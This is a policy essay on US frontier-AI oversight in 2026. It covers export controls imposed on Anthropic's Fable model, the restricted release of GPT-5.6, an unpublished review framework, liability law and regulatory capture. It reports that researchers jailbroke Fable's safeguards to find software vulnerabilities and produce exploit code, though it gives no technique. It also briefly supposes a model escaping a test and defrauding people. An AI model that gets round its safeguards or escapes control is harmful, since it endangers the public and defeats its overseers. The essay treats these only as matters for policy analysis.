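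This was compulsory, and it was literally a license requirement. Export law allows the department to notify a company privately, in what officials call an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this case as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

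The legal basis was doubtful. One of the regulations the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by people from a few countries, such as Russia and China. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter nevertheless covered all foreign nationals and did not identify any such use. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. The rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user gets answers without seeing the model's weights, and the department had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that foreign developers copy models by collecting huge numbers of answers, so access leaks the technology.

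The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the government's authority was at least plausible, but noted that the House had felt the need to pass a bill in January extending export controls to remote access. Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, and used it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described this as making a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could do the same things.

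Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to exaggerate the problem. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and by Anthropic's account CAISI later agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Anthropic seems to have had the better technical argument, though the government may have had other, secret evidence.

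Anthropic also objected that no developer can make a model impossible to jailbreak, so a rule against any jailbreak would halt almost all new frontier releases. Presumably the government did not want that, so it must have been willing to tolerate some jailbreaks, but it never published a rule specifying which ones.

### The terms of Fable's return

On June 30 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had responded to the government's pressure by training a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

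Lutnick's letter recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The department reserved the right to require a license again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter contained no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal.

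Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes an effort with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to write a common scale for jailbreaks. Their draft would score how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily people can find it. These criteria are sensible, but the companies drafting the standard would have to meet it themselves, and they began only after the government had enforced a standard it hadn't disclosed.

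### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI's case was different because no official is known to have ordered anything. On June 26 the company announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked for the limited release, and that the company did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials were approving access customer by customer. About 20 organizations received access. The list was not public and nobody could apply to join it, according to the law firm Steptoe.

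OpenAI could lawfully have refused, but its agreement is weak evidence that it felt free to say no. It had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model, and it wanted officials' help with a wider release.

General release began on July 9, after the administration approved it. Quartz (2026) reported that CAISI had evaluated the model, and that Sam Altman named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as the officials involved. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. The public did not learn what the concerns were or how much risk the officials thought remained. Altman also confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a government equity stake. If the government took a stake, it would profit from releases it had approved.

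### A framework the public can't read

On August 4 the White House showed its voluntary review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies. Fortune (2026) reported that those present agreed to it and that the administration did not plan to publish it. The June order classified the cyber benchmark but not the framework. An unnamed official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026) that the White House was not obliged to "broadcast" the framework just because it was unclassified.

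Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the model, with no single office in charge.

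Leaving out open models makes the framework much weaker against catastrophic risk. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so open models have the strongest case for careful review before release.

Companies outside the meetings could not tell whether the framework would ever apply to them. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the text was still unpublished in mid-October.

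### The September accord

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed a document that Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Trump posted the text on social media that night.

The accord's four voluntary steps include adopting "robust internal controls", hiring an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and having a committee of each company's board evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He planned to appoint about 10 people to watch over the effort. Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, said afterward that how to address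 AI's "very real risks" was still under discussion.

The reported terms set no limit on risk and give nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. They are weaker than California's SB 53 in one important respect, because a large developer that breaks its published framework can face a penalty under that law. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting, but Congress did not vote on the accord, and Senator Warner's AI bill was blocked the same day.

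| | Legally required? | Who decided | Criteria | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | No | The president, with the NSA director choosing which models count | Classified cyber benchmark | The order, but not the benchmark |
| Limits on Fable and Mythos | Yes | Commerce Department | None disclosed | Bloomberg published the June 12 letter four days later |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | No known order | Commerce, Treasury and the National Cyber Director | None disclosed | OpenAI's account |
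| August framework | No | Officials from several agencies | Key terms undefined | Press reports only |
| September accord | No | The companies, with a planned oversight committee | Each company's own controls | The accord |

### Was this licensing?

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, argued in June that the order was presented as voluntary testing but was creating involuntary preapproval. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day OpenAI announced its restricted release, Ball wrote that events had proved him right. He had an interest in the matter, since he was leaving the foundation for OpenAI at about that time, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. But the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank with no such tie, reaches much the same conclusion in *The Trump Administration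 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

Ball is right about the effect but probably overstates the order's role in it. The Commerce Department's power over Fable came from export law, and Lutnick could have sent the same letter even if Trump had signed nothing on June 2. The order mattered more for OpenAI because it gave officials a recognized way to ask for a delay, and the example of Fable then made the request hard to refuse.

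Ball had already proposed other ways to govern frontier AI. His 2025 paper with Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers as companies instead of ruling on each model, and another of his proposals that year relied on private governance bodies. Under either approach, a developer would know its obligations before it had a model ready for release, but the public would not necessarily learn how much risk was acceptable.

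The White House denied that it was conducting any oversight of AI models (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Its executive order presents the policy as cooperation on a new security problem, without the "overly burdensome regulation" that might slow American companies. In September Trump said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and the accord left open the possibility of turning its steps into law over time.

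There is a reasonable case for this approach. Officials had a review framework about two months after the order, while Guha and colleagues expected a licensing agency to take months or years to set up. Voluntary testing also lets the government learn what to look for before Congress sets the rules. Some secrecy is also justified, because a detailed public benchmark of hacking ability could show attackers which models to use. But that doesn't justify withholding which officials review a model or what they can ask a company to do. And the Fable order was neither voluntary nor self-policing, so the administration can't defend it as either.

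### What a statute would have to add

A statute would not automatically fix these problems, because the government used one against Fable. The Export Control Reform Act let officials impose a license requirement immediately, by private letter and without public comment. Congress wrote the act mainly for physical goods and technical information, and had never voted on whether officials should decide who may use an AI model.

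Some bills introduced since 2024 would have supplied part of what was missing. Romney's bill, which expired in January 2025, would have given developers an explanation and an appeal. The FRONTIER Act, still before Congress, would make the Commerce Secretary justify a finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" at a hearing. Its provisional orders would last only 45 days, whereas Lutnick's controls had no known end date. A hearing would have been a good place to test whether Fable could do anything that weaker models could not, and the evidence now public would probably not have met the Act's standard.

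Amodei, who in 2025 had asked Congress only for a disclosure law, wrote in June 2026 that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models with unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also wanted protection against political favoritism. That concern was reasonable because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the Fable order, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models. Published criteria would have made it easier to tell whether officials were punishing a company or responding to a danger.

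Notice, hearings and appeals mostly protect developers and their customers. Legion Legaltech could go to court over the order that cut off Fable. People who thought officials had approved GPT-5.6 too quickly had no published explanation to criticize and no procedure for requesting reconsideration. Romney's bill would have left them in the same position.

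## What official approval does to liability

Someone who had no say in an official approval may still be able to sue if the approved product harms them. A statute that removes that right authorizes harm in a concrete sense, because the injured person must bear a loss that someone else would otherwise have to pay for. Whether an approval has this effect depends on who granted it and what the legislature wrote about lawsuits.

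### A refinery, a canal and some pigs

A company gets the strongest protection when a legislature itself authorizes what the company does. Gulf Oil built a refinery at Milford Haven in Wales under an act of Parliament, and a local resident sued over the smell, noise and vibration. In *Allen v Gulf Oil Refining* (1981), the House of Lords held that nobody could sue over a nuisance that was the inevitable result of running a refinery on that site. Gulf had to prove that the nuisance was inevitable, and it could still be sued over any nuisance it could have avoided by building and operating the refinery with care.

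In *Manchester Ship Canal Company Ltd v United Utilities Water Ltd (No 2)* (2024), the UK Supreme Court confirmed the rule that whatever a company properly does under statutory authority is "lawful action of which no-one is entitled to complain". Courts therefore require express words or a necessary implication before they conclude that Parliament took away a claim. United Utilities, a water company, had discharged foul water into a canal and argued that the water legislation barred the canal's owner from suing. The court rejected this argument because better infrastructure could have prevented the discharges, and Parliament had not authorized avoidable pollution.

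A permit from an official has much less force than statutory authority. English farmers had planning permission for pig houses, but their neighbors still won a nuisance claim. According to Estates Gazette's summary of the ruling, the appeal judges held that planning permission is "not a licence to commit nuisance" and is not equivalent to statutory authority.

An AI license from an agency would resemble the farmers' permission more than Gulf's act. A developer could still argue that Congress, by creating the license, had accepted whatever harm licensed models inevitably cause. English judges treat harm as inevitable if it couldn't feasibly be prevented with the science of the time and at practical expense, and nobody yet knows how to make a model that users can't jailbreak. But a particular catastrophe is only a possible result of releasing a model. And nuisance law protects the use of land,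 whereas the victims of an AI disaster would more likely sue for negligence or over a defective product.

### Passing the test is evidence of care

American courts usually let a company tell the jury that it complied with a safety regulation, but the jury can still find the company at fault. In *Gryc v. Dayton-Hudson* (1980), a four-year-old girl's cotton pajamas caught fire at a stove. The fabric met the federal flammability standard, but the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld $1 million in punitive damages on evidence that the manufacturer had known for years how easily the fabric burned.

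Under this rule, an AI developer could show a jury that its model had passed every required test, and the victims could show that its engineers knew what the tests missed. The duty of reasonable care in SB 1047 would have worked similarly. This seems the right default for AI because the developer will often know more about a model's dangers than the people who wrote the tests.

### A catheter and a drug

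Preemption can end a state claim before any jury hears it. Charles Riegel was having a blocked artery opened when a Medtronic balloon catheter burst, and he needed emergency surgery. The FDA had approved the catheter before it went on sale. Federal law forbids states to set requirements for medical devices that differ from the federal ones or add to them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the duties a jury enforces in a state negligence case are such requirements, so Riegel's claims about the catheter's design and labeling could not proceed. Patients can still sue under state law if the manufacturer broke the federal rules.

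A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court let Diana Levine keep her award against Wyeth even though the FDA had approved the company's antinausea drug and its warning label. Levine, a Vermont musician, had lost part of her arm to gangrene after an injection of the drug. Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA.

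If Congress created a federal AI license and barred states from adding "requirements" for licensed models, a court could follow *Riegel* and dismiss negligence suits, even if the law never mentioned lawsuits. Legislators who only meant to stop states from passing conflicting AI statutes might block these suits without realizing it.

Strict licensing could also weaken victims' claims. A regulator might reasonably forbid a developer to change an approved model without permission. After a disaster, the developer could then argue that it had no lawful way to make the model safer. Makers of generic drugs won with a similar argument in 2011, because federal rules required their labels to match the brand-name labels. Congress could avoid both problems with a sentence stating that a license does not affect anyone's right to sue.

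### Certification in exchange for protection

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework combined licensing with private lawsuits. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, Congress should also clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. That 1996 provision protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorize competing private bodies to certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers that chose to join would get a safe harbor from tort claims, which are private claims for wrongful injury, when customers misused their models. The families of people killed by a customer's homemade pathogen, for example, would have no tort claim against a certified developer. Ball thinks the developer probably should face liability,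 however, if a model escaped from a test and began defrauding people.

Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, an organization that sponsored California's SB 813 and hoped to become a certifier under it. The March 2025 version of the bill went further than Ball's paper. Certification of an AI model or application by a private organization designated by the attorney general would have been a complete defense to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The defense would have covered careless customers too. *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that version, gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, puts its cars on the road anyway, and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer.

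The committee also pointed out that a company using a certified product would have a reason not to look for dangers, since what it learned might later help prove intent. Certifiers competing for clients would have a reason to lower their standards. Consumer lawyers added that a developer didn't need the defense if the standards were good, because it could already tell a court that it had followed them.

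Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which victims could rebut with evidence. The version of SB 813 that Governor Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 omitted the presumption too. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, which is close to the ordinary rule in the pajama case. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, and the state must announce that its audit criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

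### Illinois's shield for the largest disasters

Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which Senator Bill Cunningham filed in February 2026, would have shielded developers from liability specifically for catastrophes, which the bill calls critical harm. The shield would have applied if a developer had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model doing something without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime if a person did it.

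The shield would therefore have applied only to the most serious harms. If a developer's carelessness let someone use a model to kill 99 people with a chemical weapon, and nobody else was seriously hurt, the families could have sued for negligence, but they could not have done so if 100 people had died.

Companies would have had to do little to earn this protection. The protocol had to summarize the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill set no minimum for any of them, and the developer had to follow the protocol only until the model's release. A developer could also qualify by having a similar protocol and an agreement that let a federal agency evaluate its models, regardless of the results. OpenAI and Anthropic already had testing agreements with CAISI, the federal evaluation center, so a voluntary test with no pass mark might have helped bar victims' claims under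 state law.

OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who thought the bill required far too little. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter to its liability when it does something highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in a case involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". The advocacy group Secure AI Project reported that 90 percent of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to a Wired article excerpted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The group was campaigning on the issue, and few people would say yes to a question about exempting companies, but 90 percent is still a large majority.

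In May OpenAI disavowed the shield. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* quotes written testimony from the company's Caitlin Niedermeyer, who said OpenAI had backed the bill for other reasons and had been "silent" on the shield. This is hard to accept, since the shield was the bill's main legal effect and the bill's sponsor had described it as OpenAI's initiative. SB 3444 never left committee. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the audit law Illinois enacted instead.

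Another bill in the same session, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), would have helped victims by setting rules for suing AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings.

### Where SB 53 and Congress leave private claims

California's SB 53 leaves existing legal claims in place but gives catastrophe victims no new ones. It preempts recent city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but that preemption does not affect negligence suits.

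The federal position is less settled. The Great American AI Act was the June 2026 draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. *US Federal*, by Samp, Tobey and colleagues at the law firm DLA Piper (2026), reports that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models for three years. It would have left state laws of "general applicability" alone. Negligence law applies generally, so most suits should have survived. A developer accused of training a model carelessly could still have cited *Riegel* and argued that a verdict against it would regulate development. The victims would probably have had the better argument, but establishing it might have taken years in court.

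The FRONTIER Act's preemption concerns disclosure and audit duties, which negligence suits do not enforce, but a clause expressly preserving private claims would still be worth adding. The June draft relied on civil penalties sought by the federal and state attorneys general. These penalties punish a company but do not necessarily compensate its victims.

Hawley also took a more direct approach in September 2025, when he and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people injured by AI systems sue under a federal product liability law.

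### One disaster under two licenses

Suppose a regulator licenses Heron, the imaginary model from the certification example. A user gets around its safeguards and makes a pathogen that kills 2,000 people. The developer had carelessly ignored a warning about the weakness. At $10 million per life, the loss is:

2,000 × $10,000,000 = $20,000,000,000

The developer can pay $13 billion, including its insurance, before it goes bankrupt. Who bears the loss depends on what the licensing law does to the families' claims:

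| | License with liability | License with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Can the families sue for negligence? | Yes | No |
| Developer and insurers pay | $13 billion | Nothing |
| Families bear | $7 billion | $20 billion |

The middle column assumes that the families win. If they could not prove that the developer was careless, they would bear the whole $20 billion under either license. The government could compensate them, but then taxpayers would bear the loss.

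The two licenses would also affect what the developer does beforehand. Suppose this disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, and a $15 million safeguard would have prevented it. The expected loss was $20 million, so the safeguard was worth buying. A developer that could pay for all the harm, and was sure to lose in court, would have saved money by buying it. But this developer could lose at most $13 billion, so its expected liability was only $13 million, and it would have saved $2 million by not buying the safeguard. If its license had shielded it from liability, it would have saved the full $15 million.

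The regulator could have required the safeguard as a condition of the license if it had known about the weakness, but the warning had gone to the developer. Liability gives a company a reason to act on dangers that only its own staff know about, which a license can't easily do.

### Damages too large to pay

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" when it could not pay for the harm it might cause. The problem gets worse as the disaster gets larger. Take a developer worth $1 trillion and a release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. In the SB 1047 example, the expected loss from such a release was $80 billion. The owners can lose at most the company, so their expected financial loss is:

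0.000001 × $1,000,000,000,000 = $1,000,000

Fear of liability would justify spending at most $1 million to remove a risk that costs everyone else $80 billion. Even that figure overstates the incentive, because nobody would be left to sue after human extinction. The company's executives would have a strong personal reason to avoid killing everyone, including themselves, but that reason does not come from the law, and they may judge the gamble worthwhile for themselves when other people would not.

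Compulsory insurance would help with disasters that insurers can afford to cover, because an insurer would check the developer's precautions before insuring it. Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases when the same conduct also risked a disaster too large to compensate. For example, if a model escaped and did $10 million of damage, the developer might have to pay far more because the escape could have been much worse. This would make a company pay for the risk while it still has money and the victims are alive. But, like incident reporting, it depends on a smaller accident happening first.

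### The case for a shield

If damages can't deter the worst disasters, victims may lose little by giving them up in exchange for precautions that work in advance. This makes Ball's proposal attractive, because a developer would have to meet a standard above ordinary care before anything went wrong. A lawsuit would come afterward and might bankrupt the company without changing anything.

Ball also doubts that lawsuits work well even for harms that companies can afford to compensate. Juries have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and by most estimates only about half of the money in tort litigation reaches victims. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left vaccine makers, aircraft manufacturers and day care providers struggling to get insurance. A small AI company might face the same trouble, and a large one might withhold a useful medical model because a single verdict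 could ruin the company.

Ball also compares AI with electricity and the telephone. People can't sue a phone company because a swindler used its lines, however many people lost money. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests, as Anthropic pointed out in the debate over SB 1047. Ball's own list of useful safeguards includes monitoring for illicit requests, which people don't expect of an electricity company.

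Vaccines are a better precedent for a liability shield. Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine manufacturers in 1986, but it also created a program to compensate people injured by vaccines. Ball cites an estimate that about 85 percent of the program's money reaches them. The limits on nuclear operators' liability also come with money set aside for victims. SB 3444 and the original SB 813 would have taken away claims without creating a fund to compensate victims.

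## Whether a licensing authority would refuse

A license is a public decision only if the authority might refuse it. Refusing to license a frontier AI model would be hard because the applicant would be a very rich company that had supplied most of the evidence and might already have spent a billion dollars on training. American officials can stop a leading developer, as the Commerce Department did when it forced Fable off the market in June 2026, but they acted in a hurry and against a company the administration was already fighting. Nobody has yet run an ordinary licensing office for AI, so the evidence on whether one would refuse comes from lobbying, the government's existing evaluators and other industries.

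### How companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. By this definition, an official has not been captured if they approve a safe model because the company supplied good evidence, or approve a dangerous one through an honest mistake.

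In January and February 2024, Wei held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None of the interviewees worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it, out of 17 |
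|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Funding or otherwise shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| The social or technical status of industry figures | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |

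Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of those doubted that AI developers were doing this at the time.

The sample was small and non-random, and Wei's table may have prompted some of the answers. The interviewees were also describing influence on legislation, since no agency was licensing models. But a former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. That remark applies directly to licensing, because most of a license review would be about technical details.

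Industry also has far more lobbyists. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, a year in which the number of such lobbyists rose 120 percent. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public argument and violations or contentious readings of existing law. They want policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency, but their count can't show how serious the problem is. They did not try to measure how much capture occurs, and reporters are more likely to write about a lobbying campaign than about an uneventful meeting.

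Some evidence, however, suggests that companies are not overwhelming agencies with technical material through public comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,664 substantive public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments introduced less evidence than others of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. But a licensing decision would depend on test results that only the developer and the agency might see.

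### The people who test models for the government

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that AI companies are interested parties. An authority with its own testers would depend less on their expertise.

Britain's AI Security Institute had roughly 100 employees from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies in May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). They had found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, so people with industry backgrounds can evidently find fault with the industry's products. But the institute only passes its findings to the developers, who try to fix the problems. A licensing authority with the same findings would have to refuse every model or decide which major gaps it could accept.

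Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026) reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding of CAISI, the American evaluator, and more than three times the staff. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026).

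By the autumn the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. One of the advisers was Sean Cairncross, whom Altman had named among the officials involved in the review of GPT-5.6. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that center officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

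These events suggest that an American licensing authority might yield to pressure from the president at least as readily as to pressure from the industry. It would then refuse some models, but perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety. A House committee advanced a bill in June to write the center into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would make the center harder to abolish, though it might not stop a president from replacing its head.

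An examiner who hopes to work for an applicant later also has a reason to avoid antagonizing it, even if nobody offers anything improper. Wei's interviewees disagreed about how much movement between government and industry mattered in 2024, but several expected it to matter more once rules existed. One compared AI to nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts were both unaffiliated with the industry and unlikely to want a job there later.

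Hiring more examiners would help, but only up to a point. Carpenter and Ezell note in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and that regulators see hundreds, if not thousands, of indicators for each bank every quarter. Yet the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

### Applications that arrive too late

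Even an official with no ties to the industry would find it harder to refuse a finished model than a planned one. In 2024, *Certified Safe* projected that training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. Suppose such a model would bring $1.5 billion in benefits, and an official approves any project whose remaining benefits exceed its remaining costs, including expected harm.

| | Application before training | Application after training |
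|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Training cost still to pay | $1 billion | None |
| Largest expected harm the official would accept | $500 million | $1.5 billion |

After training, the $1 billion is spent whatever the official decides, so the official is right to leave it out of the calculation. The same honest official, using the same rule, would therefore accept three times as much risk because the company applied late. Companies would soon learn to train their models before applying.

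A late refusal also achieves less. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug that fails in development sits on a shelf, with little danger that anyone will seize and use it. Someone could still steal a rejected AI model, and the company could keep using it internally if the license covered only public release.

The law may make late refusals even harder. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that procedural due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes something away, requires a clear rule about when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. If they acquire it when training finishes, a company refused a license after training would have a stronger claim in court than one refused before training began.

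The obvious remedy is the two-stage review in *Certified Safe*, which requires permission before training and again before release. Congress could also tell officials to judge a finished model as if the company had not yet spent the training money. That would seem wasteful in individual cases, but companies would no longer gain by applying late.

Officials would also hear that a refusal helps China. According to Wei's interviewees, companies regularly tell policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race". A licensing officer would find this argument hard to resist, because people might notice a lost lead within months but would never see the disaster that a refusal had prevented. Drug regulators have more reason to fear a wrong approval, because a harmful drug produces victims and a scandal, while a wrongly approved AI model with a small chance of causing a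 catastrophe would probably produce neither.

### What a refusal rate can show

The FDA's record on new drugs shows that an agency that works closely with a wealthy industry can still refuse applications. Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA examined 302 applications that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012 in *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval of Initial Applications for New Drugs* (2014). The agency approved 151 of them on the first attempt and another 71 after the company resubmitted. The remaining 80, about a quarter, had not won approval.

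An AI authority that refused only 2 percent of applications could still be strict, because companies might be applying only with models they expected to pass. Carpenter and Ezell explain that an approval regulator probably demands more proof than a company would demand of itself, which gives the company a reason to run more tests. Some of those tests will persuade it to fix or drop a product before applying.

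Suppose that companies develop 100 models, of which 20 are too dangerous to release. These invented figures compare a strict authority with a deferential one:

| | Strict authority | Deferential authority |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models that companies drop before applying | 18 | 0 |
| Applications | 82 | 100 |
| Refusals, all of dangerous models | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal rate | 2.4% | 2% |
| Dangerous models released | 0 | 18 |

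The two authorities refuse applications at nearly the same rate, but the deferential one lets 18 dangerous models through and the strict one lets through none. The difference comes from what companies do before they apply, which official refusal statistics don't include.

*Certified Safe* credits Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, with rejecting thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects. Strictly speaking, Kelsey kept asking for better evidence until the manufacturer withdrew its application, so statistics that count only formal refusals would miss even this famous case.

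Approvals can be misleading too, because an authority that dislikes refusing can approve a product on condition that the company studies it further. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies, or 31 percent. An AI authority that relied on similar promises might approve models based on safety work that companies never finish.

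An authority could let outsiders judge how strict it was by publishing its refusals, the applications withdrawn, and the changes it had required. Independent experts could test it more directly by hiding a dangerous ability in a model and submitting it without warning the reviewers. If the reviewers approved several such models, it would be hard to attribute their low refusal rate to good deterrence. Such checks matter more for AI than for most products, because smaller injuries may not expose a lax regulator before a catastrophe does.

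### The objection critics made in 2023

The same week Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* raised the capture objection, calling the idea Altman's "regulatory moat". The group, which favors less regulation, argued that OpenAI could easily afford compliance costs that would discourage startups from growing. It also feared that officials would use licenses to pressure companies politically, for example by refusing to license a conservative chatbot.

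The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, reached a similar conclusion without accepting that AI regulation was needed to avoid catastrophe. In its *Framework for Legislating on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), EFF warned that a commission with licensing power "would likely relegate the development of AI to Big Tech". It wanted open-source development to continue, partly because this would train experts outside the large companies who could help policymakers with oversight.

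In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that the lobbying for licensing could itself "be seen as regulatory capture", and that if it succeeded, companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders instead of answering them. They also thought licensing would bring a delay of a few years at most, because the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019.

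These critics mainly feared that a license would keep small companies out, whereas most of Wei's interviewees feared weak rules across the industry. An authority could fail in both ways at once. It might reject small applicants for incomplete paperwork while approving everything from the market leaders, and its overall refusal rate would still look reasonable. In *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), Blumenthal told Axios that there was a way to ensure companies with fewer resources could comply, but he didn't say what it was.

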